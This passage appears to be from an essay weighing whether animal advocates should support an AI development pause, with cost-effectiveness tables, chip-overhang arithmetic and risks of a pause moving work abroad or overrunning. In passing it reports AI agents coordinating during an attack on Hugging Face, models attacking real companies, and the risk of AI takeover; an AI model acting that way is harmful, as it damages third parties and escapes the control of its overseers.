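The animal movement is much bigger than the pause movement. Funders estimate that farmed animal groups spend roughly $200 million to $300 million a year worldwide. The Humane League alone employs more than a hundred people, whereas PauseAI started with a handful of paid staff and many volunteers. One per cent of farmed animal groups' annual spending would be roughly $2 million to $3 million, comparable to Irreplaceable's whole campaign.

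Any estimate of how much that money would raise the chance of a pause is a guess, but a simple calculation shows which guesses matter. Suppose that all pause campaigns together spend $100 million, and that each million raises the chance of a pause by the same amount.

| Chance of an effective pause | Share of that chance due to campaigning | Chance added by $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 10% | 1 in 50,000 |
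| 10% | 25% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |

The threshold from the earlier comparison with campaigns for meat chickens was one in 5,000, which the middle row only just exceeds. The next million could achieve more than the average million, since the pause movement is still small, or much less, if the outcome depends mostly on Trump and Xi.

Incidents could change these numbers a lot. More accidents would make a pause more likely even without campaigning, which reduces the share of the credit that campaigners can claim. But an accident also gives prepared campaigners an opening. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026), posted on 3 September, quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another during the Hugging Face attack. Senator Sanders unveiled his bill 20 days later (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A group that has already drafted a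 law and found sponsors may achieve more in the month after an incident than in the previous three years.

Not all of the animal movement's skills would transfer to a pause campaign. Cage-free campaigns work because a supermarket can give in at a fairly small cost and keep selling eggs, whereas a pause campaign asks an AI company to stop the work its value depends on. The movement's experience with ballot measures is more relevant. Animal groups have written them, collected signatures, won statewide votes and defended the results in the Supreme Court. They have also helped residents stop new factory farms, which is much like stopping a data centre. William Lawrence, who has just won a seat in Congress from Michigan, built his candidacy on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development.

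But some of the rural residents fighting data centres are farmers, who may not want animal activists beside them. The eight states that have banned cultivated meat all have Republican legislatures. A Republican senator who would support a pause to protect jobs might back away if it looked like a vegan project, and supporters would need 67 senators to override a veto. Animal advocates can reduce this risk by joining as ordinary citizens and making no demands about animals. But then nobody will ask for an exemption that lets companies keep training models to care about animals, or for limits on taking wildlife to other planets.

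Campaigning for a pause could also alienate allies inside AI companies. Claude's constitution includes concern for animals because people at Anthropic were willing to put it there, and they may be less willing to listen to a movement that wants to shut down their work. This risk is probably smaller than it was a few years ago, now that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies have asked for ways to control the pace of AI. It may also help if one group campaigns for a pause while another works with the companies. In experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. They measured the public's stated views of campaigners, so AI researchers might react differently.

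### If chips pile up during a pause

A pause on training wouldn't by itself stop factories from making chips, or researchers from finding more efficient methods in small experiments. When the pause ended, developers could start using the additional chips and better methods all at once. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs would normally grow fourfold each year. After a three-year pause, a developer with the money and the chips could train a model with 64 times as much computing power as the largest run before the pause. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a ban on training would reduce demand for chips. But companies would still want chips to run existing models, and many of those chips can also train new ones.

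Catching up after a pause has both benefits and risks for animals. If developers make up three years of a five-year pause, transformative AI arrives only two years late. With q at 0.5, the harm from delay falls from two and a half years' worth of present suffering to one. But alignment researchers would have less time to study intermediate models, and food regulators would have less time to adjust. If a bad future would last 1,000 years, and catching up made it just 0.15 percentage points more likely, that would cancel out the year and a half of suffering avoided.

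One answer is to restrict chips. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a plan they wrote with more than two dozen other researchers. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but can't efficiently train new ones. Governments would still have to deal with existing training chips, but the stock wouldn't keep growing. The plan has a drawback for anyone who worries that today's models might suffer, since the new chips would be designed to run more copies of them.

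Many pause supporters also say they want a pause that covers chips and algorithms and ends gradually, so they would consider a pause followed by a sudden jump a failure. But campaigners can't choose which version legislators pass, so they have to consider the failed versions too.

### If the work moves elsewhere

If only the United States paused, Chinese companies could catch up and take the lead, and American researchers might move abroad. If a law exempted national security, the most advanced work might move from companies to the military, where outsiders would see even less of it. One of Amodei's main reasons for opposing a pause is the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. thezvi replies that the American lead is bigger than Amodei suggests and that other measures could hold China back, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

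Suppose a pause has a 20 per cent chance of handing the lead to a developer under whom animals have a 20 per cent chance of a good future instead of 50 per cent. This risk lowers their overall chance by 6 percentage points, so the pause would have to raise it by more than that in other ways to benefit them. Most work on AI values so far has been done through Western companies, and a military laboratory has little reason to care how its models answer questions about animals.

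Chinese AI wouldn't necessarily be worse for animals, though. China's government included cultivated meat in an agricultural plan in 2022, while some American states have been banning it. Which country leads also matters less for animals if the values of today's models don't survive into transformative AI. It would still matter if the country that took the lead were more careless about alignment, because that would raise the risk of an AI takeover.

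### If a pause comes too early or never ends

When a pause passes without any visible benefit, people may conclude that the danger was imaginary. James Watson signed the 1974 call for a moratorium on recombinant DNA and later said it had been a mistake. An early pause could therefore do animals more harm than good by making a later one less likely. Suppose an early pause improves animals' long-run odds by half a percentage point but lowers the chance of a later pause from 30 to 15 per cent, and the later pause would have improved the odds by 5 points. The lower chance of a later pause is an expected loss of 0.75 points, so the early pause leaves animals 0.25 points worse off overall.

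Supporters can answer that this objection was good in 2023 but is weak now, because current models have attacked real companies and researchers have plenty to study. Waiting for the perfect moment is also risky, because nobody will know for certain which model is the last safe one. Bostrom would rather do most of the pausing once AGI exists. His plan needs a government that can stop an industry within months, when that industry has the most to lose. A campaign with no earlier wins may not be able to arrange this.

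A pause might also last much longer than its supporters intended. An agency that polices AI would employ people whose jobs depended on the rules, and no politician would want to lift them just before a disaster. Suppose a five-year pause has a 20 per cent chance of lasting 50 years longer than planned. Its average length is then 15 years, and the average harm from delay triples. If q is negative, though, animals would be better off if the pause lasted longer.

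Many supporters of a pause say it couldn't overrun, because they would end it only when there was broad agreement that it was safe to do so or that the risk was worth taking. But people may never agree, and animals can't tell anyone that they are waiting. Lawmakers could instead set the restrictions to expire on a fixed date unless renewed, as Texas and Indiana did with their bans on cultivated meat. Someone would then have to argue for each renewal, and animal advocates could ask what the pause had achieved since the last one.
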